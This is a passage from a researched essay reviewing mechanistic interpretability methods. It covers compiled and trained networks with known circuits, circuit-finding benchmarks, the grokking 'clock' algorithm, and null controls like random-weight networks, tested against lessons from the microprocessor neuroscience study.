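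These heads perform a fairly general operation, and the prompt determines what they look for. A researcher who used only prompts about fruit might call them fruit heads, which would be the same mistake as naming a transistor after Donkey Kong. Unlike the 6502, which has no built-in information about apples or barrels, the language model learned in training that apples are fruit. Earlier parts of the model supply that information to the heads, which use it to pick out the apple. The researchers could also find the question in the heads' activity and move it to another prompt.

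When the question came before the list, transferring the queries had much less effect. Sharma and colleagues found that the model then relied more on checking items as it read them and storing a mark on those that matched. Someone plotting tuning curves would have a good chance of finding such marks. Llama-70B can therefore do the same task in a processor-like way or a more brain-like way, and the order of the prompt influences which one it uses.

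### What full access adds

Some researchers are also optimistic because artificial networks are much easier to study than brains. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) notes that researchers can read out every parameter and activation, data that any neuroscientist would envy. Olah listed six such advantages in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* and urged his field to exploit them as ruthlessly as possible. The table compares his list with what Jonas and Kording had with the chip.

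| Olah's advantage | The chip study |
|---|---|
| record every unit's response to any number of inputs | every unit, but only three games starting up |
| know every connection and its strength | yes |
| many units are copies of one another | largely, with one type of transistor and many repeated circuits |
| construct an input that strongly activates a chosen unit | no |
| disable, force or rewrite any part | yes |
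| study exactly the same system as other researchers | yes |

Jonas and Kording had most of these advantages and still learned little about how the chip computes. They lacked control over the inputs.

Olah's third advantage also applies less to language models. Networks that classify images often use the same weights to look for a pattern in every part of an image, so a researcher needs to study each detector only once. Olah counted about 1,000 distinct units in the early layers of one such network, compared with about 150 million neurons in the corresponding area of a human brain. Language models also reuse their weights at every position in a text, but they still have billions of different weights.

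Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that neural networks should be much easier to understand than biological systems because they are closed, deterministic and built by people. The simulated chip was also closed and deterministic, and it was built by people in a stronger sense, since its designers chose what each circuit would do. Quanta Magazine says the developers of a language model are about as involved as a gardener watching a tomato plant grow. The chip supports Potts against people who say that interpretability is impossible, because engineers understand it. But it doesn't show that current methods will succeed when researchers have full access to a system, and Potts accepts that these methods may not be enough.

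Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, draws a much stronger conclusion from the chip, arguing that interpretability methods such as probing and activation patching repeat Jonas and Kording's mistake on vastly larger systems. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, while the chip has about 3,500 transistors. Seol is right that complete observation doesn't guarantee understanding. But activation patching is an experiment, whereas most of the chip analyses only looked for patterns in recordings. And if weights are like a program, as Olah suggests, the fair comparison is with a very large program rather than the transistors that run it, and programmers do sometimes work out what such programs do.

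Access is more useful when each experiment builds on the previous one. Benster describes how a researcher could have worked this way on the chip, first varying the voltages on a single transistor until its behaviour was clear, then doing the same with a handful of transistors and recognising a logic gate, and then moving on to a small circuit such as an adder. A gate with two inputs has only four combinations to test. An adder for two bytes and a carry has 17 inputs and therefore 2¹⁷, or 131,072, combinations. Jonas and Kording's simulator would test all of these in little over two minutes, at one per clock cycle. The researcher could then use the wiring diagram to combine the findings into the kind of account that engineers give.

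The method works only if the researcher knows where each circuit begins and ends, because nobody could test every combination of inputs for thousands of transistors at once. Benster adds that we don't know whether the brain divides into a hierarchy of modules. There is some evidence that parts of trained networks can be separated from the rest. Olah mentions a project in which researchers rewrote a large section of an image network from scratch and spliced it into the model. Petrucco says nobody could redesign a part of the nervous system while keeping its connections to the rest the same, but this seems possible for at least one part of one artificial network.

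Todd and colleagues' study shows what repeated experiments can add. At first, the researchers could not tell from a correct answer which procedure their network had used. If a string contained "dp = p" and later required the value of dp, the network might have copied the earlier answer, or it might have inferred from another fact, "dc = c", that d leaves other elements unchanged, as adding zero does. The researchers therefore listed five procedures the network might be using and built a set of strings to test each one. When testing a procedure other than copying, they removed the facts that would let the network copy the answer. The network answered 92 to 100 per cent of the questions correctly in four of the sets, but only about 60 per cent in the fifth, which required it to chain several facts together. After these tests, the researchers patched activations to find out how the network carried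 out the four procedures it had learned.

Jonas and Kording wanted this sort of control over the code their chip ran. But Todd and colleagues could list the candidate procedures because mathematicians know the rules that groups obey, just as an engineer knows to look for adders. Nobody has such a list for most of what a language model does. Olah considers this one of the hardest problems in his work, because researchers can't design an experiment to distinguish between explanations they haven't thought of.

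His fourth advantage gives them a partial solution for image networks. A program starts with an image of random noise and keeps adjusting it to make a chosen unit more active. If a whole dog's head appears, the unit probably responds to more than an ear or a patch of fur. The result depends somewhat on the limits researchers place on the image to keep it recognisable, but it can suggest an explanation nobody had considered, which they can test by ablating the unit.

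### An experiment that would tell the two apart

Researchers could vary the operation and the subject separately to find out whether a part of a language model works more like a piece of a processor or more like a Jennifer Aniston neuron. The table shows what they should expect in two idealised cases after ablating a part.

| Task | If the part selects items from lists | If the part represents fruit |
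|---|---|---|
| choose the fruit from a list | fails | fails |
| choose the vehicle from a list | fails | works |
| write a sentence about fruit | works | fails |
| write a sentence about vehicles | works | works |

The first task can't distinguish the two cases, so a researcher who used only that task would be in much the same position as Jonas and Kording with their three games. Choosing the vehicle and writing about fruit can distinguish them, because each task should fail in only one case. Writing about vehicles should work in both, so a failure there would suggest that the ablation had done wider damage. Sharma and colleagues' heads fit the selection column fairly well, since they worked for professions as well as objects. Their failure on rhymes, though, shows that the operation isn't fully general. The features that let a game-playing network detect one enemy are closer to the fruit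 column.

Researchers would have to ablate groups of components as well as single ones. Disabling one transistor stopped at least one game in 55 per cent of cases, but Sharma and colleagues often found that changing a single head had too little effect, partly because other heads could compensate. Researchers would also need to test prompts with the question before the list and after it, since a part may matter for only one of these orders. If most parts of a model fitted the selection column, labels based on the inputs that activate them would often be as misleading as the tuning curves on the chip. If most fitted the fruit column, such labels would deserve more trust than the chip study suggests.

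## Tests of interpretability methods on networks with known answers

Interpretability researchers can get ground truth by choosing an algorithm first and then building a network that carries it out. Checking interpretability methods against such a network is the kind of test Jonas and Kording asked for, with a network in place of the chip.

### Compiling a program into a network

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The program is written in RASP, a small language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. Some operations do the same calculation at every position in the text, as feed-forward layers do. Others select certain positions and average a value over them, as attention heads do.

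Their main example computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The program marks each x with 1 and every other token with 0, selects the current position and all earlier ones, and averages the marks over the selected positions. For the input "x a c x" it works like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
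| Selected positions | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| Average of marks | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

At the third position, the attention head gives each selected position a weight of about 1/3, so the output is 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3.

To compile the program, Tracr first draws it as a graph of operations and lists the values each operation can produce. It translates each operation into a ready-made block of weights and assigns the blocks to layers so that each runs after the ones it depends on. It then gives every variable its own place in the network's working memory and writes out the weights. In the counting network, this memory is a list of 14 numbers per position, with twelve for the input, one for the mark and one for the fraction.

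Researchers can then check a method's results against the program. For example, a probe could detect from the input numbers whether a token is x, before the network has computed the mark. But the program shows that the attention head gets this information only from the mark, so it would be wrong to conclude from the probe that the head gets it directly from the input numbers.

Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, with mostly zero weights and no overlap between variables. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a network to convert compiled weights back into programs. It reproduced more than 30 per cent of the test programs exactly, and more than 70 per cent of its programs did the same thing as the originals. A method could succeed on compiled networks by exploiting their tidiness, so Lindner and colleagues treat success as a minimum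 requirement. A method that fails on them might still work on trained networks, because it may rely on properties that only trained networks have.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing their memory into fewer numbers. The counting network worked about as well with 6 numbers as with 14. When they compressed a network that sorts numbers, it stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its internal activity became less like the original's. The original network had a separate place in memory for each position a number could move to, while the compressed one seemed to store the position as a single quantity. The compressed network was more realistic, but the program no longer described exactly how it worked.

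### Training a network to contain a chosen circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) aimed to make networks that look natural but have known circuits. They started with a compiled network, assigned each part of its circuit to a part of a new network, and trained the new network from scratch. During training, they ran both networks on one input while patching in activations from another. They then adjusted the new network's weights to reduce any difference between the two outputs.

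This procedure alone doesn't prevent the rest of the network from interfering. Suppose the circuit should compute 3x + 2 and the assigned part does so, but two spare parts add x and −x to the output. Their contributions always cancel, so the network passes every test of the assigned part. Someone who patched only one of the spare parts would see the output change and might reasonably include that part in the circuit. Gupta and colleagues therefore patch the spare parts during training as well, and penalise any effect on the output.

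The collection has 86 networks. The circuits in 85 of them come from compiled programs. The last network contains a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had described in GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI. The circuit performs indirect object identification, which means completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

The new weights have a similar distribution to those of ordinarily trained networks. However, Gupta and colleagues found that setting some parts outside the intended circuits to zero changed the output. They acknowledge that the intended circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, although many researchers consider setting parts to zero an unreliable test.

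Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the networks to compare methods that search for circuits automatically. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, a method that learns which parts of the network it can discard. An earlier comparison, which relied partly on circuits that people had found by hand, had not shown which of the two was better. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses the network's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, to estimate the effect of patching each connection. EAP did poorly, but a refined version that combines several gradients did about as well as ACDC.

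The ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues made the networks. Their training left the gradients very small, which could have hurt methods that rely on gradients. Each network is tiny and performs only one task, so a method's success on it is weak evidence that the method would work on a large language model. Failure on these networks is stronger evidence against a method than failure on compiled networks, because a method that can't find the only circuit in a small, fairly natural network probably won't find one circuit among thousands.

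Even a perfect score would show only that a method found the right parts. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that *Tracr* and *InterpBench* both provide networks for testing whether a method can locate a circuit, but that there has been little testing of explanations of what the circuit's components do. In the counting network, a method could get full marks for selecting the attention head without showing that the head computes an average. The 2026 benchmark checks AI agents' explanations against the original programs.

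### Scoring methods on ordinary language models

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) covers more realistic cases. Its main tasks are indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. It uses one small network with a known circuit and four ordinary language models, the largest of which is Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

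Nobody knows the true circuits in the four ordinary models, so the benchmark scores a proposed circuit by its faithfulness, which is how well it preserves the model's behaviour when researchers patch everything outside it:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing)),

where m is how strongly the network prefers the right answer to the answer for an altered prompt, and "nothing" means that every component has been patched. If m is 4 for the whole model, 0 for nothing and 3 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.75. The benchmark calculates this for circuits of many sizes and averages the distance from 1, so a lower score is better.

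For the network with a known circuit, the benchmark measures how well a method ranks true connections above false ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5. The table compares the two kinds of score on the indirect object identification task.

| Method | Ranking of true connections (higher is better) | Distance from GPT-2's behaviour (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| patching each connection exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 |
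| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP, refined with several gradients | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| learning which connections to keep | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| comparing activity without intervening | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| random circuit | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Exact patching had the best score on GPT-2 but did worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues had run this slow method on fewer examples, which may explain some of its failures. They also point out that the method tests connections one at a time, so it can miss how they work together. The method that never intervenes did fairly well on the known circuit but badly on GPT-2. We can't tell from one small network which score deserves more trust, but a high faithfulness score evidently doesn't guarantee that a method finds the right connections.

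Researchers have since concentrated on faithfulness. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which three teams entered eight new circuit-finding methods. Combining the scores of several existing methods worked well, as did dropping connections whose effects were inconsistent across examples. The results include no score for any new method on the network with the known circuit, so we can't tell whether the gains came from finding circuits closer to the real ones.

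Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the more faithful of two equally large circuits is also the better one. They measured faithfulness as the similarity between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's, and defined the better circuit as the one whose answers to new prompts more often matched the full model's. They compared circuits that four search methods had found in language models. With ordinary patching, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method.

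The problem appeared even without a search method. Geng and colleagues altered known circuits by swapping some connections for others, then compared the altered versions with the originals. On one InterpBench network, ordinary patching led to the wrong choice in 1.1 per cent of comparisons. Setting everything outside the circuit to zero raised this to 71.7 per cent, and the wrongly chosen circuits matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often than the alternatives. Replacing the surrounding activity gives the remaining parts inputs they wouldn't normally receive, so a circuit can score well because it works under these unusual conditions. Restoring some of the original signals corrected the choice in 96 of 100 selected cases. But Geng and colleagues also judged which circuit was better by its answers while the rest of the network was patched. A circuit that is better by this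 standard need not contain more of the known mechanism, although the altered circuits' answers generally got worse as the researchers replaced more of the original.

### Sparse autoencoders against plain units

The benchmark's other half tests whether researchers can find where a model stores a particular concept. For example, adding 17 and 25 involves carrying a one, but adding 30 and 47 doesn't. If researchers have found where the model stores the carry, copying what is stored there from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. The score is how often the model's answer after copying matches the one the researchers' hypothesis predicts.

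Mueller and colleagues compared plain units with features from existing sparse autoencoders, and trained a program to choose the most relevant units or features. A third method, distributed alignment search, learned new directions specifically for the concept. The table gives some of the scores, averaged over the model's layers.

| Concept and model | Plain units | Autoencoder features | Directions trained for the concept |
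|---|---|---|---|
| position of the right answer to a science question, Gemma-2 | 63% | 54% | 76% |
| carry, Llama-3.1 | 47% | 38% | 54% |
| a city's continent, Gemma-2 | 66% | 64% | 75% |
| a city's language, Gemma-2 | 54% | 53% | 62% |

Autoencoder features had a lower average than plain units in all 16 comparisons that included both. When Mueller and colleagues considered only the best layer, the features beat plain units by one point in three comparisons. Two of these were the city concepts in the table, and the third was the carry in Gemma-2, where every method performed at chance. Sparse autoencoders assume that concepts often don't line up with single units. The success of the trained directions suggests that this is true, but the autoencoders didn't find better directions for these concepts. Researchers chose the concepts in advance, so the benchmark didn't test whether autoencoders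 can discover concepts nobody had thought of.

Artificial data allow a more direct test. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment that mixed 3,200 known features into lists of 100 numbers, with only a few features active at a time. Three of four types of autoencoder reproduced 67 to 73 per cent of the variance in the data but recovered almost none of the true features. The fourth recovered nearly all of them in one version of the data. The data had exactly the structure that sparse autoencoders are meant for, so a wrong assumption about networks can't explain the failures. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly accurately using the wrong features.

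The scores researchers use to compare autoencoders need testing too. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes deliberately damaged autoencoders and a perfect one, built directly from the known features. A useful benchmark should rank the perfect one above the others. The perfect autoencoder is a positive control, which Jonas and Kording's experiment lacked.

### What happens when the analyst knows the answer

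In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay (2022) objects to relying on known answers because someone who knows the right answer may credit a method with finding it when they reached it partly through their own knowledge. In the chip study, for example, Jonas and Kording needed the schematics to identify what their groups of transistors did. Lindsay adds that testing methods only on neat, artificial systems may lead to methods that find only the explanations people already expect.

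The first worry applies less to automatic scoring. The known answer can't bias a program that ranks connections in an InterpBench network, although the program's designers could still adjust it until it scores well. Mueller and colleagues reduce that risk by keeping some test examples private. The second worry is harder to deal with, because people wrote the programs in the known networks. Even searching for the carry means assuming that a language model adds as a schoolchild does. When the methods failed to find the carry, Mueller and colleagues couldn't tell whether the methods had missed it or the model had none.

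Lindsay proposes testing neuroscience's tools on ordinary trained networks whose workings nobody knows. These are more like brains than a microprocessor is, since their units combine many inputs and work in parallel. They also let researchers check a hypothesis immediately with an experiment that would be impossible in an animal. Lindsay calls a hypothesis that survives such a check "experimentally-validated understanding", and grades each method's result:

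- nothing, or nothing interpretable;
- an intuition too vague to act on;
- an insight that suggests a new experiment;
- an insight that the new experiment confirms.

For example, suppose a network recognises handwritten digits in images with several kinds of visual noise, and an analyst uses dimensionality reduction to separate activity related to the digit from activity related to the noise. If the separation is real, removing the noise-related activity should help the network recognise digits. If it doesn't help, the analyst's interpretation is false, however appealing it is.

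Lindsay wants researchers to choose the methods and networks in advance and report every result, so that failures aren't lost. The approach doesn't suit every method, partly because artificial networks usually have no natural equivalent of features such as the brain's oscillations. But earlier work on networks had already shown that sharply tuned units matter less to performance than neuroscientists had assumed, which cast doubt on one favourite tool. Lindsay and the computer scientist David Bau made the case again in 2023 in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*. They say in the abstract that the tests would be most useful for learning about the tools themselves.

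A successful experiment can still fit several explanations. In the digit example, removing noise-related activity might help because it strengthens the digit signal in some other way. The experiment is a strong test only if other plausible explanations predict a different result.

### An algorithm nobody had programmed

The network that learned clock arithmetic comes close to what Lindsay asked for. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using 30 per cent of the possible pairs. The network first memorised these pairs, and only much later began to answer almost all the others correctly. The researchers knew the right answer for every pair but not how the network computed it.

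They concluded that it turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150. The total is 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60, or 2 o'clock. The network represents an angle by its sine and cosine, and combines two of them with the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb),

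where a and b are the numbers and w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, the frequency. It then scores every possible answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right.

A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network used five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added the scores. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

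Nanda and colleagues first noticed that activity throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers changed. This suggested the algorithm but didn't establish it. They then found that activity along each of the directions that determine the network's output closely followed the sine or cosine of w(a + b), as the identities require. A sum of five cosine terms accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the scores for all 1.4 million combinations of a, b and c.

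Their interventions are better evidence. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, and removing all the others slightly improved it. When they replaced the network's final scores with those from their formula, its error on new pairs fell to about a fifth of what it had been. The formula therefore passes a version of Jonas and Kording's replacement test, and the result would earn Lindsay's highest grade. It shows that researchers can recover an unexpected algorithm from a trained network. But this network does one small mathematical task, and the researchers could test it on every possible input.

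Later work showed that a similar network may use a different algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add with a remainder after division by 59. Those with ordinary attention used the procedure above, which they call the Clock. When they fixed the attention so that it no longer depended on the input, the network also placed the numbers on circles but used what they call the Pizza. It takes the point halfway between the two numbers and works out the answer from the direction of that point. Its scores follow

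|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor makes the network less certain when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. On a clock face, 12 and 6 are opposite each other, and so are 1 and 7. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint can't be used to tell that one sum is 6 and the other 8. The network compensates by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. It answered 32.8 per cent of the questions correctly with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

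Finding circles in a network therefore doesn't show which algorithm it uses, and neither does a fairly good fit to one algorithm's formula. For each isolated circle in the Pizza network, the Clock formula explained about 75 per cent of the variance in the scores, while the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent. Someone who had tried only the Clock formula might have attributed the rest to noise. Zhong and colleagues could distinguish the algorithms because their formulas predict different scores for numbers that are far apart. They also found networks that used neither algorithm.

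The Clock and the Pizza may not be the final descriptions either. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) re-examines both types of network alongside two simpler designs, and says only that the networks are "claimed" to learn these algorithms. Other researchers have extended the approach to new tasks, starting with more general group operations in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023).

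Multiplication with a remainder seemed to need a much messier algorithm, because the network appeared to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the earlier analysis, which measured the network correctly but used waves suited to addition. When dividing by a prime, every nonzero remainder can be produced by a power of one suitable number, so multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents. With 7 as the prime and 3 as the suitable number, 3² leaves a remainder of 2 and 3⁴ leaves a remainder of 4. Their product, 3⁶, leaves a remainder of 1, as does 2 × 4 = 8. When the analysis used waves that follow the exponents, only a few frequencies stood out, and the network turned out to multiply by adding exponents on a circle.

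## Checks for results that look like explanations but are not

A method that finds a planted circuit may also report a circuit where none exists. When there is no known answer to check against, a researcher's sense of understanding a network is a poor guide. Lindsay cites the philosopher Carl Craver's warning that understanding and misunderstanding are often equally pleasant. But researchers can still repeat an analysis on different data, remove parts in groups as well as one at a time, run the same method on a network with random weights, or list every explanation that passes a test. Such checks have exposed misleading results similar to several of those in the chip study.

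### Tuned units that matter little

The work on tuning is now history, since it dates from 2018 to 2021 and mostly concerns image classifiers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether a unit's tuning predicts how much the network needs it. They measured tuning by

selectivity = (highest − rest) / (highest + rest),

where "highest" is the unit's average activity for its favourite class of image and "rest" is its average activity for all the other classes. A unit that averages 9 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.8. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. The researchers then ablated each unit in turn and measured how much worse the network performed.

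If selectivity indicated importance, removing the most selective units would do the most damage. In a small network that read handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095, where 1 would be a perfect match. Removing many of the highly selective units had hardly any effect. In a network that classified small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. A follow-up, *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* (2018), found that selectivity was strongly related to importance in early layers but less so in deeper ones. With a larger set of photographs, it found no regular pattern.

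According to The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?*, Lindsay's team reached a similar conclusion about the artificial equivalent of grandmother cells, units that fired only when certain objects were in the image. When the team traced the flow of information through the network, they found that these units' selectivity was an accident and that the units had nothing to do with the network's overall ability to recognise things.

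Removing single units is a questionable test of importance, however, as Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Selectivity considered harmful*. If several units carry the same information, removing one of them changes little even when the network can't do without the information. They therefore changed the training instead, so that it minimised

error − α × average selectivity.

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. Penalising it in one network raised accuracy on new images by more than 2 per cent. In another, the penalty cut average selectivity to about a twentieth of its original level, close to zero, and accuracy fell by only about 2 per cent. Even a small reward for selectivity made the networks clearly worse. The researchers also checked that the selectivity hadn't moved from single units to directions that combine several units.

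These networks therefore didn't need the units that an investigator would notice first. Selective units may still matter in ordinary networks, since a network that can't use one solution may learn another. The result also concerns only selectivity for whole classes, such as dogs. Leavitt and Morcos mention a study by Ukita (2018) in which removing units sharply tuned to the orientation of edges did more harm than removing other units.

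A unit's apparent tuning can also mislead researchers about what it responds to. In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues studied BERT, an early language model from Google, by collecting the sentences that most strongly activated a chosen neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, recount that these sentences at first showed a compelling pattern, but that with a different dataset the same neuron responded most strongly to other kinds of sentences.

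Suppose a neuron responds to sentences that contain many proper names. In an encyclopaedia, the sentences that activate it most might all be about royal families, while in a newspaper's sports pages they might all be team line-ups. Someone who used only the encyclopaedia would conclude that it was a "royalty neuron", much as someone with only three games might find a Donkey Kong transistor. Hendrycks and Hiscott, critics of mechanistic interpretability, say that people often find exceptions to the simple roles researchers assign to neurons or circuits. Testing a neuron on a second dataset is an easy way to find some of these exceptions before publishing the label.

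### Ablations that miss what a part does

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) contains a tiny network in which redundancy hides each unit's role when only one is ablated. The input X is either 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1.

| Intervention | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| set A to 0 | 0 | 1 |
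| set B to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| set A to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| set B to 1 | 1 | 1 |

Someone who ablates A and B one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Ablating both shows that the network needs at least one of them. Setting A to 1 when X is 0, which is the same as patching in A's activation from a run where X is 1, also shows that A can control the output. Patching A's activation from a run where X is 0 into a run where X is 1 changes nothing, because B still supplies the 1. A researcher who patches only in that direction may therefore miss A.

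Language models have this problem too. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues found that ablating components that had looked important could leave a model's behaviour unchanged, because other pathways compensated. They called this the hydra effect. A small effect from an ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant. Researchers can ablate several components together, but, as with the radio, there are too many combinations to test them all. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that redundant pathways may depend on the context, so nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate them.

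An overall score can also hide damage. Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2018 experiment in which Zhou and colleagues removed class-selective units from image classifiers. Accuracy fell for particular classes, though not always for the class the unit responded to most, and often rose for others, so overall accuracy sometimes barely changed. Amjad and colleagues, also in 2018, reproduced the weak effects of removing selective units one at a time, but their results from removing increasingly large groups of units suggested that selectivity was useful. The low correlations that Morcos and colleagues reported may therefore partly reflect redundancy. The training experiments, which don't rely on ablation, are better evidence that networks can work without class-selective units.

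Interventions can also make a part look more important than it is. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that patching a chosen direction may activate a dormant pathway that the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs. The output would then change as the researcher predicted, but the explanation would misrepresent how the network normally works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) report that Wu and colleagues defended their method against this criticism partly by arguing that the explanation still let researchers predict and manipulate the network. That is a good answer for someone who wants to control a model, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the model does without intervention.

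### Structure in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. In a standard analysis, parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the task. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of tests. A scan divides the brain into many small blocks, and the analysis tests each one, so some will pass by chance. With 50,000 blocks, for example, and a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm in each, about 50 would appear active even in a dead brain. The study contributed to a wider reassessment of neuroscience methods.

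The salmon was a null control, a test on a system where the method should find nothing. For a neural network, the natural equivalent is a copy with random weights. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues used this check on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. The maps could still look plausible after the researchers randomised the classifier's weights.

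*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the same check to probes. The researchers randomised BERT's weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and looked for patterns of activity that correlated with whether a review was favourable. They found some, but did not expect them to survive a correction for the number of tests. A probe trained on the random network also did better than guessing, even on sentences it hadn't seen, and correcting for the number of tests does not remove this result. The network's activity does carry information about sentiment, because a random network still treats each word consistently, so "awful" and "wonderful" produce different patterns. The probe can use this difference between the words even though the network has not computed sentiment.

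The researchers therefore recommend comparing a result with random networks instead of with guessing. They calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks).

If the trained network beats all of 20 random ones, p is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers used 100 random networks. Probes for sentiment did better than guessing in every layer of the trained BERT, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. The trained network's advantage did grow in the later layers. When the probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers were statistically distinguishable from the random networks.

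Some results pass this check. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it first assigns to words, already accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent by the last layer. The trained network's final layers did clearly better, so the model had learned something about geography beyond what was in the embeddings. Comparing the probes only with guessing would have credited the later layers with all of the probes' accuracy, including what the embeddings already provided.

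Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same test to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained the autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Another language model described each feature based on the texts that activated it, then used the description to judge which words would activate the feature. The scores for these judgments overlapped between trained and random networks in the largest model, but differed more in the smallest.

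Heap and colleagues also included a control that gave a word new random numbers each time it appeared. In this control, the descriptions did little better than chance. Researchers could therefore use the scoring method to detect nonsense, but not to distinguish what a network had learned from what was already in the text.

Defenders of the autoencoders can point out that a random network does transmit real structure. Suppose that the input x is a sum of a few active features, s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + …, as sparse autoencoders assume. Multiplying it by a matrix of random weights W gives

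Wx = s₁(Wd₁) + s₂(Wd₂) + … .

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active with the same strengths, so an autoencoder can still find them. Heap and colleagues suggest this explanation, and in experiments with artificial data they also found signs that the non-linear steps in a random network can make activity look sparser than the input. If this explanation is right, the autoencoder correctly describes something in the data, but the result tells us as little about learning as the chip's clock signal did about the chip's computation.

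A different measure did separate the cases. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. Features from random networks mostly responded to one word or a few. In trained networks, the spread increased from layer to layer, as it should if later layers represent more abstract things. The spread alone isn't enough, because it was also high in the control with fresh random numbers. A feature looks abstract only if it responds to many different words and has a description that predicts them. The researchers regard this measure as preliminary and don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

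*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, from 2026, used a different null control, pairing a trained language model with a partly random autoencoder. In one version the researchers fixed the features' directions at random values, and in another they fixed the patterns that trigger each feature. In a third, they let the directions change during training but kept them close to their random starting points. This version nearly matched fully trained autoencoders. Its feature descriptions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and it did as well at editing facts, for example making a model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French.

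These results are less damaging than they first appear, because the third version was only partly random. Under its rule, training could supply up to 36 per cent of a direction's squared length. The versions with fixed parts did worse on some measures. One type of autoencoder reproduced 85 per cent of the variance in the activations when fully trained, but about 60 per cent with either part fixed. Another type scored 0.72 on the editing test when fully trained, while its fixed versions scored roughly 0.6. These two measures can therefore detect wholly random parts, but not partly random ones.

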